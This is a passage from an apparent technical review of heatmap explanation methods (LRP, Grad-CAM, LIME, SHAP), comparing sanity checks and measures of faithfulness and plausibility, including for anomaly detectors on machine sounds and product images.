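The result for gradient times input is more relevant to LRP-Z, because the two methods give the same map on ReLU networks. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomised. The ranking of the signed scores lost all similarity to the original almost at once, but the ranking of their absolute values did not. So the signs depended on the weights, while the visible shape came largely from the input. Someone who looks only at the shape of an LRP-Z map, or at absolute values, could easily mistake a picture of the input for an explanation of the network.

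Passing the test proves little, since a map of random noise would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that failing may also depend on the task. Guided Backprop passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

### Why some LRP rules ignore the last layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the criticism to LRP. They focused mainly on the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes back only positive relevance. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and over many layers the results converge regardless of the starting point.

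Suppose each layer has two neurons. One passes 70% of its relevance to the first input and 30% to the second, and the other passes on 40% and 60%. The table shows the share that reaches the first input when all the relevance starts at one neuron or the other.

| Layers passed | Starting at neuron 1 | Starting at neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

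If the two neurons stood for "faulty" and "healthy", the heatmaps for the two classes would be almost the same after five layers.

Sixt and colleagues found this in real networks. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph were practically identical. LRP with α = 2, β = −1, in Bach and colleagues' convention, had the same problem. LRP-Z does not, because it is a form of gradient times input. Grad-CAM and LIME also avoid the problem, because neither changes the rules for passing values back through the network.

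This seems to conflict with the results of Arras and colleagues, whose best version of LRP used α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer and still found the object that the question was about. This is probably because convolutions mix neighbouring positions only gradually. Later layers can still determine how strongly LRP marks each region, even if they have little influence on which details it marks within the region. The CNN in their network was also small. An engineer can check for the problem by making heatmaps for both "faulty" and "healthy" from the same recording. If the heatmaps look the same, the method isn't explaining why the network chose one class over the other.

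### The reply: a flawed test

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, argue that weight randomisation is a poor way to rank methods. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP do badly on that test, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the team used blurred patches to cover the parts each method marked in 1,000 photographs.

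One reason is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two noisy maps have a covariance near zero, so they look very different by this measure even if neither contains any information. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps them pass.

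The other reason is that a network with randomised weights keeps some of its original behaviour. If the early layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no later layer can use the grass, whatever its weights, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to remain influential. If one of two equally large groups of neurons is ten times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' theorem gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of overtaking a positive contribution from the stronger one after the weights above them are randomised. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising one layer barely changed the outputs, so an unchanged heatmap was correct.

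They still accept that a heatmap should change when the network changes. They argue that the test can show whether the heatmap changes at all, but that a larger change doesn't make a method better.

This is a convincing objection to ranking methods by SSIM, but it doesn't fully answer Sixt and colleagues, who also compared heatmaps for different classes in an intact network. The early layers limit how much these heatmaps can differ, but other methods showed clear differences where the alpha-beta maps were nearly identical. The contradiction Binder and colleagues start from is also less puzzling than they suggest, because most of the photographs contain one main object, and a method that marks it regardless of the class will do well in tests that cover the marked parts. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a possible compromise,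 which is that such maps show the input information the network used and don't score each input's importance.

Newer versions of the test avoid comparing pictures. One that *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses calculates how much more complex the heatmap becomes when all the weights are random:

(complexity with random weights − original complexity) / original complexity

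This test may not be useful for judging Grad-CAM. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM's values on this test and two related ones were at or near zero regardless of the network's accuracy, and concludes that the tests are unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

### Do measures of faithfulness agree?

Recent comparisons suggest that some of these measures agree with each other. *DocXEval* (2026) ranked explanation methods for networks that read documents and found strong agreement among five measures, including faithfulness correlation. Another measure correlated moderately with these five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Monotonicity and infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict the effect of random disturbances, agreed with none of the others and generally gave unreliable rankings.

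Infidelity did better in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which proposes building a predictor from the explanations and testing it on fresh data. Across 1,040 combinations of data set, model and data split, the resulting ranking of four methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with the ranking by faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with the ranking by infidelity. A team using only one of these measures would often have chosen a different method from a team using another.

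Guo and colleagues hope to remove the conflict. They prove that a heatmap whose scores best match the effect of removing every group of parts would be optimal on all ten of their measures. The proof assumes that such a heatmap exists, but many networks don't have one. For example, none exists for a network whose output is 0.7 if harmonic A or harmonic B is present, plus 0.3 if harmonic C is present.

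| Removed | Fall in the output |
| --- | --- |
| A alone, or B alone | 0 |
| C alone | 0.3 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.7 |

No set of scores can match both the single removals and the paired ones. To match the single removals, we have to score C higher than B. That gives A and C a higher total than A and B, although removing A and B does more than twice as much damage as removing A and C.

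A measure that removes one part at a time would therefore rank C first, while the deletion area is smaller when A and B come first (0.60 against 0.63). The choice of measure then partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out. For a fault detector, this choice should depend on how the engineer will use the heatmap. An engineer deciding whether the network can do without one sensor needs to know the effect of removing that sensor alone, but discarding a whole range of frequencies requires knowing the effect of removing them together.

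## Explanations of detectors trained only on normal data

Nearly all the tests described so far used networks trained on labelled examples. Mey and Neufeld left open whether comparable methods would work for a strict anomaly detector. Such a detector has no fault class, so each method must explain some other output, and LIME needs another source of replacement values. The cause of an alarm may also be something missing.

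A classifier learns from labels to ignore vibrations that are equally common in healthy and faulty machines. A detector trained only on normal data has no such labels, so a harmless but unusual vibration can raise its score as much as a fault does.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compare three common types of detector.

| Detector | Anomaly score | What it measures |
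| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density estimator (KDE) | −(1/γ) log Σ_j exp(−γ‖x − x_j‖²) | Distance from stored normal examples x_j, mainly the nearest |
| Autoencoder | ‖x − r(x)‖² | Distance from the network's own reconstruction r(x) |
| Deep one-class network | ‖φ(x)‖² | Distance from the centre of normal data, using features φ(x) computed by a network |

Here ‖·‖² is a sum of squares, and a larger γ gives the nearest examples more influence.

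### A missing harmonic

An autoencoder comes with a simple heatmap, the error map, which shows the squared reconstruction error at each input. But the place where the error appears need not be the place that caused it. Suppose a healthy motor's harmonic is always half as strong as its fundamental, and an autoencoder rebuilds both from the fundamental alone:

r(x) = (fundamental, ½ × fundamental)

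A fault then removes the harmonic. The input is (4, 0), the reconstruction is (4, 2) and the anomaly score is 0² + 2² = 4.

| Method | Fundamental | Harmonic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error map | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 0 |
| Error sent back through the network by LRP | 4 | 0 |

Gradient times input can't mark the harmonic, because its value is zero. LRP marks the fundamental because the network used it to rebuild the harmonic. Both inputs affect the score, which would drop to zero if the harmonic returned to 2 or if the fundamental also disappeared. A technician would probably want the harmonic marked, since that is what changed.

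### The score that Grad-CAM differentiates

Grad-CAM needs a single number to differentiate, and for an autoencoder the obvious choice is the reconstruction error. For one input, the gradient with respect to an activity A in the network is

∂(x_i − r_i)²/∂A = −2(x_i − r_i) · ∂r_i/∂A

Suppose more activity raises the reconstruction r_i at input x_i. If a vibration is missing, r_i is larger than x_i and the gradient is positive. If the autoencoder fails to rebuild an unexpected peak, the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU would remove the negative value. Standard Grad-CAM could therefore mark missing vibrations but leave out extra ones, which are often the clearer sign of a fault. Keeping the negative values avoids this.

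Grad-CAM also misses part of the input's effect on the error. It includes the effect through the network but leaves out the direct effect, which comes from comparing the reconstruction with the input.

### Rewriting a detector as a network

LRP needs layers to pass relevance through, and a KDE has none. Ruff and colleagues point out that many detectors are exactly equivalent to a network that extracts features, computes distances and then pools the distances into one score. For a KDE, LRP first divides the score o(x) among the stored normal examples:

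R_j = o(x) · exp(−γd_j) / Σ_k exp(−γd_k)

where d_j is the squared distance to example j. With γ = 0.5 and two examples at distances 4 and 10, the nearer one receives 95% of the relevance. The next step divides each share among the inputs:

R_i = Σ_j R_j · (x_i − x_ij)² / d_j

The relevance an input receives depends on how far it is from normal, not on how large it is. A missing harmonic can therefore receive relevance, while a loud resonance of the usual strength receives none. This avoids two weaknesses of LRP-Z on fault classifiers. However, squaring hides whether a vibration is too strong or too weak.

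For a deep one-class network, ordinary LRP propagates relevance through the layers below the distance step, so inputs of zero again receive no relevance under the basic rule. For an autoencoder, Kauffmann and colleagues treat the reconstruction as a constant, which makes their LRP map identical to the error map.

Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023) do the opposite in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*. They treat the input as a constant, assign each output its share of the reconstruction error, and send these shares back through the network. This is the version of LRP in the table above, apart from a constant factor. On a picture of a damaged hazelnut, the error map marked the nut's outline as well as the damage, while their map concentrated on the damage. Two methods called LRP can thus give opposite explanations of the same autoencoder.

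### What LIME should put in the gaps

LIME can use the anomaly score as its output, but the value that replaces hidden parts of the image is harder to choose than for a classifier. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) shows the problem on a photograph of wire mesh with one bent wire. Covering the bent wire with the average of the training images leaves a blurred patch, which is itself an anomaly, so the score may stay high and LIME would treat the bent wire as unimportant. A patch from the most similar normal photograph doesn't work well either, because the wires don't meet at its edges.

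They also tested a method that searches for a suitable replacement by minimising

m(x̂) + γ · distance(x, x̂)

where m is the anomaly score and x̂ has to match the original wherever LIME or SHAP keeps the input. On the mesh, the search found pictures that looked the same as the original, bent wire included, but that the detector scored as more normal. It had exploited a weakness in the detector instead of repairing the mesh.

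The table shows how well SHAP's heatmaps agreed with labelled anomalies, as AUROC in percent. The accounts come from a simulated company, and auditing experts identified the features that revealed each fraud.

| Replacement value | Company accounts | Wire mesh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the training data | 74.4 | 64.5 |
| Zeros | 82.1 | 67.8 |
| Most similar normal example | 56.0 | 66.8 |
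| Result of the search | 88.6 | 57.7 |

LIME using averages was the best choice for the accounts, with a score of 75.7, but the worst for the mesh, where it scored 56.6 and random noise scored 50.2.

These scores measure plausibility. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) instead reports a test of faithfulness. The researchers changed the features each method selected and measured the reconstruction error again. The error fell more when they changed SHAP's features than when they changed LIME's or a random selection. SHAP and LIME used the same background data.

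### Checking explanations of detected defects

An autoencoder's reconstruction can also supply the replacement values. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, used reconstructions this way to explain a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained together with a second network that is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real pictures. They trained the VAE-GAN on normal photographs of hazelnuts and screws from MVTec. It detected 62 of 70 defective hazelnuts and 97 of 119 defective screws, and its overall accuracy was 90% for hazelnuts and 80% for screws.

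The team compared LIME and SHAP heatmaps with outlines of the defects, using IoU. This measures plausibility, and the scores are generous because the team chose the threshold for each heatmap that gave the highest IoU. Even so, many heatmaps missed the defect. On one hazelnut with a cut in its shell, both methods marked the top of the nut, where the reconstruction was poor. On another with a small hole, LIME marked the border until the team redrew the segments to follow the known outline of the hole. SHAP did slightly better than LIME overall.

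Rashid and colleagues conclude that the detector flagged some items for the wrong reasons. The design makes this hard to establish. As they define it, LIME's output for an altered picture is the mean squared difference between that picture and the original:

f = (1/N) Σ_(replaced segments s) Σ_(p in s) (x_p − r_p)²

where N is the number of values in the picture. Each replaced segment adds a fixed amount, whatever happens to the others. LIME's linear model therefore only has to recover the total error in each segment, which is already available from the error map. The 5,000 altered copies add nothing about how the network works.

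The alarm also depends on a different number, the largest error at any single pixel. A broad area of moderate error could dominate the LIME map while one pixel in the defect triggers the alarm. Locating that pixel would be a more direct check.

### Right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's gestures. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for detectors with the same problem among their three types, using MVTec and a set of artificially corrupted handwritten digits. They defined

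Clever Hans score = detection AUROC − cosine similarity between heatmap and defect mask

with both terms in percent. The table gives the highest score for each detector on MVTec, with the similarity that it implies.

| Detector and product | AUROC | Cosine similarity | Clever Hans score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep one-class network, toothbrushes | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Autoencoder, bottles | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
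| KDE, wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |

On a bottle with a large stain in the middle, the autoencoder's map marked fine details near the edge. On wood with small holes, the KDE's map marked the grain.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the detectors' structure more than accidental patterns in the data. With many inputs per picture, all distances between pictures become similar, and a KDE then roughly measures the distance from the average normal picture. Every piece of wood differs from that average in its grain. The autoencoder could reconstruct the stain more easily than the details at the edge. Averaging the scores of all three detectors gave a lower AUROC than the deep network alone but brought the heatmaps closer to the masks.

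However, the Clever Hans score can be high simply because the detector needed only part of the defect. Suppose a detector recognises every 1,000-pixel stain by its 100 most unusual pixels, and a faithful heatmap marks only those pixels, all equally. Every marked pixel is in the stain, but the cosine similarity is √(100/1,000), or 32%, which gives a Clever Hans score of 68.

The score also assumes that the heatmap is faithful, so that any mismatch comes from the detector. Tritscher and colleagues avoided these detectors because of the Clever Hans findings. They chose another with high detection accuracy, assumed it was sound, and attributed mismatches to the explanation method. But the Clever Hans findings suggest that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a sound detector.

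### A prediction that the heatmaps got right

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), because they used heatmaps to predict a failure and then produced it. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the research, reports that the work has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the figures here are from the preprint.

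The main detector, D2Neighbors, scores a picture by its distance from the nearest normal pictures. On five MVTec products it reached an average F1 of 0.92 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). LRP maps mostly marked the real defects but also gave some relevance to the background. To find out why, the researchers inserted a step that converts the picture into spatial frequencies and back without changing the score. The background relevance came mainly from high frequencies, meaning very fine detail.

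The team switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths them slightly. If the detector depended on fine detail, this smoothing should worsen its performance.

| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, smoother resizing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with a blur at the input | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with a blur at the input | 0.97 | 0.96 |

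D2Neighbors missed 26% of defects after the change, up from 4%, even though the images were better. PatchCore, which compares features from a pretrained CNN, was less affected. Blurring the input largely solved the problem for both.

This is evidence that the LRP maps for D2Neighbors are faithful, at least about the role of fine detail, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of where a defect should be. But smoothing the pictures lowered every anomaly score, so resetting the alarm threshold might have recovered some of the missed defects. The experiment also doesn't show whether another explanation method would have given the same warning.

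### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

In January 2026, two studies tested explanations of anomaly detectors for machine sounds. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 14 types of machine, with 1,000 for training and 200 for testing per type. A CNN trained on normal sounds turns each spectrogram into a list of features, and the anomaly score is the distance between those features and the features of normal recordings.

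The team divided the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into five equal bands and set one band at a time to zero. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each band's average heatmap score with the change in the detector's output when that band was set to zero. A correlation of 1 means the heatmap scores and the output changes rank the bands in the same order.

| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest for any machine | Highest for any machine |
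| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Occlusion covers small patches of the spectrogram and records how the output changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the input. Occlusion was best for nine of the 14 machines, but Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours it because the test also removes parts of the input.

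Grad-CAM's overall correlation is misleadingly high because the team averaged the correlations after a transformation that gives more weight to very high values. A plain average puts Grad-CAM at 0.44, below Integrated Gradients at 0.49. Grad-CAM's correlation was negative for three machines.

Each band is 1,600 Hz wide, which is 48 orders for a shaft at 2,000 RPM. The test can therefore show that a heatmap favours low frequencies but not that it marks the right harmonic. Low frequencies also tend to be the loudest, so the raw spectrogram might have scored well too, but the team didn't include it as a baseline.

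Two details of the method are unclear. The overview says that the team retrained the detector without each band, but the definition of the faithfulness score mentions only setting the band to zero. The difference matters because a retrained detector could switch to other frequencies. The paper also says that Grad-CAM uses a class score, but the alarm depends on a distance, so Grad-CAM may have explained a different output.

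A heatmap can correctly mark what a detector uses even when that evidence doesn't help detection. In a separate experiment, removing the band from 1,600 to 3,200 Hz improved detection of faulty valves. A heatmap that marked this band for the original detector could have been faithful, and an engineer could have used it to improve the detector.

### Replacing marked sounds with their reconstructions

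In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) trained two autoencoders on 4,327 normal ten-second recordings of a wood-planing machine. The standard autoencoder learned to rebuild the whole spectrogram, while the masked one learned to fill in small patches covering 30% of the spectrogram, which forces the network to use the surrounding sound.

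Over five training runs, the standard autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.885 and the masked one 0.864, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The team then compared six kinds of heatmap: error maps, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and Grad-CAM. For the gradient-based methods, they differentiated the reconstruction error.

To measure plausibility, experts marked when the anomaly was audible in 46 recordings of broken, stuck or uneven boards. The team summed each heatmap over frequency and checked whether its peaks fell in the marked seconds. The best F-score was 0.63, for the masked autoencoder's gradient map, compared with 0.55 for the standard autoencoder's error map. This score measures only timing, so a heatmap could score well while marking the wrong frequencies.

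To measure faithfulness, the team replaced the marked parts of the input X₁ with their reconstructions and ran the autoencoder again on the result, X₂:

faithfulness = max(0, 1 − error(X₂) / error(X₁))

The reconstruction is a sensible replacement value because it should resemble normal sound. The masked autoencoder scored higher for every kind of heatmap. Its error map performed best at the strictest thresholds. Grad-CAM performed worst overall across the two tests.

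However, the test favours error maps because they select the moments with the most error. Suppose the original error is 10, of which 6 lies in the marked moments. If the autoencoder rebuilds its own output perfectly and nothing else changes, the new error is 4 and the faithfulness score is 0.6, which is the share of the original error in the marked moments. The masked autoencoder's higher scores could therefore mean that its errors are concentrated in fewer moments, which would be useful to an operator but wouldn't make the explanation methods more accurate.

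One version of the test replaces only whole seconds that overlap with the experts' marks, so its faithfulness score partly reflects plausibility. Grad-CAM was at a further disadvantage because the team computed its maps at the encoder's last layer, and this autoencoder has connections that carry information around that layer.

### All three methods on one autoencoder

The studies differ in what they measure and in which methods they include.

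| Study | Methods tested | Plausibility? | Faithfulness? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020 | LRP | Yes, with defect masks | No |
| Kauffmann and colleagues, 2024 | LRP | By eye | Partly, through the change in resizing |
| Tritscher and colleagues, on replacement values | LIME and SHAP | Yes, with labelled anomalies | No |
| Rashid and colleagues | LIME and SHAP | Yes, with defect masks | No |
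| Buck and colleagues | Occlusion, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | No | Yes, by removing bands |
| Elrashid and colleagues | Error maps, Grad-CAM and four other gradient-based methods | Yes, with experts' marks | Yes, by inserting reconstructions |
| Knab and colleagues | Grad-CAM, LRP, LIME and SHAP | By eye | Yes, by altering marked points |

None of these studies compares Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME on the same anomaly score. The closest is *Interpreting Outliers in Time Series Data through Decoding Autoencoder*, by Knab, Marton and colleagues, which uses force measurements from an automotive supplier's production line. Less than 1% of the training examples were faulty. An autoencoder compressed each series of 8,192 values to three numbers, and a separate clustering algorithm identified outliers among these compressed series. This method detected 63% of the faulty series in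 the test set, and 89% of its alarms were correct.

The team altered the points that each heatmap marked and measured how much the three numbers changed, then repeated the test with each heatmap's scores shuffled. Grad-CAM and SHAP clearly beat the shuffled heatmaps, but the results for LIME and LRP overlapped with the shuffled results. On a series with a fault in its last third, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all marked that part, while LRP spread its marks more widely.

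This is some evidence for Grad-CAM, but it concerns the compression step and not the alarm. If altering a series moves its three numbers a long way within the normal cluster, that counts for more in this test than a smaller move out of the cluster, although only the smaller move would trigger an alarm. Measuring the change in distance from the normal cluster would bring the comparison closer to the question an operator asks.

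## Studies that measure plausibility and faithfulness together

Heatmaps that match a label could be faithful more often than those that don't, even though a match doesn't prove faithfulness. To test this, researchers have to measure both properties on the same networks. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel did this and also tested which parts of the input the networks relied on. They trained networks to produce heatmaps that match a mask, as Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues did with photographs of bottles, and then checked whether the networks' behaviour had also changed.

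### Clothes, backgrounds and three shortcuts

The team pasted small pictures of clothes onto unrelated photographs at random sizes, angles and positions. The network has to assign each item to one of ten classes. The item's outline serves as the label for judging heatmaps.

The team then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background chosen to go with the class, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. In the most important test it matched in only 10%, chance level for ten classes, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

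Each network learned by minimising

classification error + λ · extra term

The team tried four extra terms. Two of them change the pictures that the network learns from, and the other two constrain its heatmaps.

| Extra term | What it rewards | What it acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | Naming the item correctly when a plain colour replaces the background | Training data |
| Uncertainty | Giving all ten classes equal probability when a disc covers the item | Training data |
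| Invariance | Putting little of the heatmap outside the item | Heatmap |
| Alignment | A high cosine similarity between heatmap and mask | Heatmap |

The heatmap used in training is the absolute gradient a, scaled so that its values add up to 1. The Invariance term is therefore

Σ_(i outside the mask) a_i = 1 − Σ_(i in the mask) a_i

The sum on the right is the mass inside the label, which is also the study's main measure of plausibility. For gradient heatmaps, Invariance therefore trains the network on almost exactly this measure.

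### Four measures of success

The first measure is accuracy when the shortcut is random. The second is the network's reliance on the item:

reliance = accuracy on the item alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

The third is plausibility. The fourth, faithfulness, comes from two deletion tests, one that removes the highest-ranked pixels first and one that removes the lowest-ranked first. Let M_i be 1 if the network still predicts the same class after i steps of the first test, and 0 otherwise, and let L_i be the same for the second test. The score is

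DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

DDS stands for decaying degradation score, and n is the number of steps. Each step removes 5% of the pixels, or one segment for LIME and SHAP. With 20 steps, the eleventh counts an eighth as much as the first. With a good heatmap, the prediction changes early in the first test and late in the second.

### Better heatmaps, much the same networks

| Measure | Changing the training data | Constraining the heatmap |
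| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with a random shortcut | Up to 4.8 percentage points higher on average | At most 1.6 points higher on average |
| Reliance on the item | Clearest gains with Sufficiency, for squares and strongly matched backgrounds | Smaller and less consistent gains |
| Heatmap mass on the item | Modest gains with Sufficiency | Up to 14 points higher on average |
| Faithfulness (DDS), ResNet18 | Often lower with Sufficiency | Higher in some cases, mainly for gradient-based heatmaps |

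The networks that produced the most plausible heatmaps were not the ones that relied least on the shortcut. Even the gain of 1.6 points may be an overestimate. The main text says the team chose λ by accuracy on the random-shortcut test, although the appendix mentions the validation set. Picking the best of five values on the test set would tend to produce a small gain even if the extra term had no effect.

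Sufficiency had its own advantage on the reliance measure because it trains the network on the same kind of picture the measure uses, an item on a plain background. But it also did well on accuracy with a random shortcut, which doesn't have this problem.

None of the extra terms dealt reliably with the tint, since cutting out the background leaves the tint on the item. This case may be the most relevant to machines, because a change in screw tightness could alter the whole spectrum, and masking everything except order 1 would still leave order 1 altered.

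### Results for each kind of heatmap

The team compared six methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Invariance and Alignment improved plausibility most for the first three, which all use gradients. The gains for occlusion, LIME and SHAP were weaker and less consistent.

If a network stopped using the coloured square, the heatmaps from every reasonably faithful method should change. A gain that appears mainly in gradient-based heatmaps therefore suggests that training changed the gradients more than it changed the network's decisions.

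A network can do this by making its response to the shortcut flat. Suppose the score is

score = item + 5 · min(square, 1)

and the square has a value of 2 wherever it appears. A slightly brighter or darker square leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the Invariance term has nothing to penalise. Yet removing the square lowers the score by 5. Integrated gradients would still mark the square here, and its heatmaps improved in much the same way as the plain gradient's, so flat responses can't be the whole explanation.

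Dembinsky and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or LRP. LRP-Z would probably behave like the other gradient-based methods, because it is a form of gradient times input. Grad-CAM's behaviour is harder to predict, because the team constrained the gradients at the input and not at the last convolutional layer.

### Why faithfulness sometimes fell

The team trained one ResNet18 network with all four extra terms on pictures whose coloured square matched the class 95% of the time. The network became more accurate when the square was random, relied more on the clothes and less on the square, and produced more plausible heatmaps. But its faithfulness score fell for all the explanation methods. The team thinks training shifted the heatmaps towards the clothes more than it shifted the network itself.

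The fall could also come from the measure. A small square fits within the first 5% of pixels, so a network that depends on it changes its answer at the first step. An item of clothing covers more of the picture, and a network that uses all of it may keep its answer for longer. Suppose the item fills 25% of the picture and the network changes its answer once 15% of the picture, all of it from the item, is gone. Even if both heatmaps rank exactly the right pixels first, the scores differ:

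DDS, network that uses the square ≈ 5.5

DDS, network that uses the item ≈ 3.7

A lower score after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean a less faithful heatmap. But the same reasoning doesn't explain every result. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency lowered the score for all six methods, even though backgrounds are larger than items, so a network that switched from the background to the item should have scored higher. Adding noise to the pixels instead of replacing them led to similar conclusions.

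The team doesn't reject all training on heatmaps. It cites work on networks that locate the tip of a crack, in which the target heatmap came from the calculated stress around the crack and the training was useful. Such a target comes from the physics of the fault and may be closer to the evidence a good network needs than a hand-drawn outline is.

### When the two properties move together

A simple model helps to make sense of these results. Let u be the share of the network's evidence that comes from the labelled part of the input, and let m be the share of the heatmap's mass on that part. Then

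plausibility = m

error in faithfulness = |m − u|

Raising m makes the heatmap more plausible in every case. It makes the heatmap more faithful only as long as m is below u.

| Case | u | m | Error in faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network uses the labelled part, and a better method finds it | 0.9 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| The network mostly uses something else | 0.3 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
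| Training changes the heatmap more than the network | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.3 |

Plausibility and faithfulness improve together when the network already uses the right evidence but the heatmap doesn't show it, perhaps because it is noisy or coarse. They diverge when the network relies on a shortcut, or when someone adjusts the heatmap directly. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results as a case of the third row. The heatmap alone doesn't show which row applies.

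Training a network to resist noise is another way to change both the network and its heatmaps. Nielsen and colleagues, who found that this made heatmaps more plausible but not generally more faithful, measured faithfulness by adding a small multiple ε of the heatmap a to the picture. For small changes,

f(x + εa) − f(x) ≈ ε Σ_i a_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Among heatmaps of the same overall size, the one proportional to the gradient changes the output most, so this test almost guarantees that the plain gradient will rank as the best method, as it did in the experiments. The comparison of networks is less affected when it uses the same method on each.

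### Heatmaps trained on human attention

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the explanation method but not the networks. They used eye tracking to record where people looked, and defined plausibility as the similarity between a heatmap and the resulting map of human attention.

The team studied two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, and two object detectors, Yolo-v5s and Faster-RCNN. The classifiers named the main object in each of 144 pictures, and people either named the object or explained why the name fitted. The detectors located objects such as cars and pedestrians in street scenes. 49 people searched one set of 160 street scenes for vehicles, and 27 searched another set.

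The new method starts from the last layer's activations and gradients, as Grad-CAM does, but like HiResCAM it skips the averaging step. It has eight adjustable numbers. Four weight positive and negative values, and four control two blurs. The team tuned these numbers to make the heatmaps resemble human attention.

The results differed between the two kinds of network. For the classifiers, the tuned heatmaps were more plausible than Grad-CAM's but slightly less faithful in most of the deletion and insertion tests. Human attention maps also scored lower than Grad-CAM when tested as explanations. The classifiers probably used evidence that people didn't look at, so moving the heatmaps towards human attention moved them away from that evidence.

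For the detectors, plausibility and faithfulness mostly rose together. Human attention maps did better than the existing methods in most of the insertion tests, although the participants knew nothing about the networks. This is probably because a detector has to locate the car, so it relies more on the car itself than a classifier would.

The team also tested the parts of its method separately. Higher is better in every column.

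| Detector and version of the method | Similarity to human attention | Deletion | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yolo-v5s, without the additions | 0.36 | 0.448 | 0.010 |
| Yolo-v5s, blurs only | 0.67 | 0.561 | 0.081 |
| Yolo-v5s, full method | 0.69 | 0.566 | 0.084 |
| Faster-RCNN, without the additions | 0.54 | 0.776 | 0.056 |
| Faster-RCNN, blurs only | 0.64 | 0.669 | 0.132 |
| Faster-RCNN, full method | 0.72 | 0.670 | 0.129 |

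Blurring produced nearly all the gain in faithfulness. The original heatmaps for these detectors were patchy, and blurring spreads the marks over whole objects. People find this natural, and it also helps when a test restores those areas. A blur tuned without human data might have worked as well, but Liu and colleagues didn't report that comparison. On Faster-RCNN, the deletion score fell. They consider this score unreliable for such fragmented heatmaps, so the claim that both plausibility and faithfulness improved there depends on the insertion test.

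The most direct answer to whether plausible heatmaps tend to be faithful comes from comparing individual pictures. For the detectors, before any tuning on human attention, the correlations between plausibility and faithfulness were:

| Detector | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster-RCNN | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Yolo-v5s | 0.18 | −0.03 |

Only the two insertion figures were statistically significant. Even the largest correlation, 0.18, means plausibility accounts for about 3% of the variation in faithfulness (0.18² ≈ 0.03). Picking the more sensible-looking of two of these heatmaps would identify the more faithful one only slightly more often than chance.

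### Do networks that predict alike have similar heatmaps?

If equally good networks rely on different evidence, no single label can match faithful heatmaps from all of them. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) looked for such differences among networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures.

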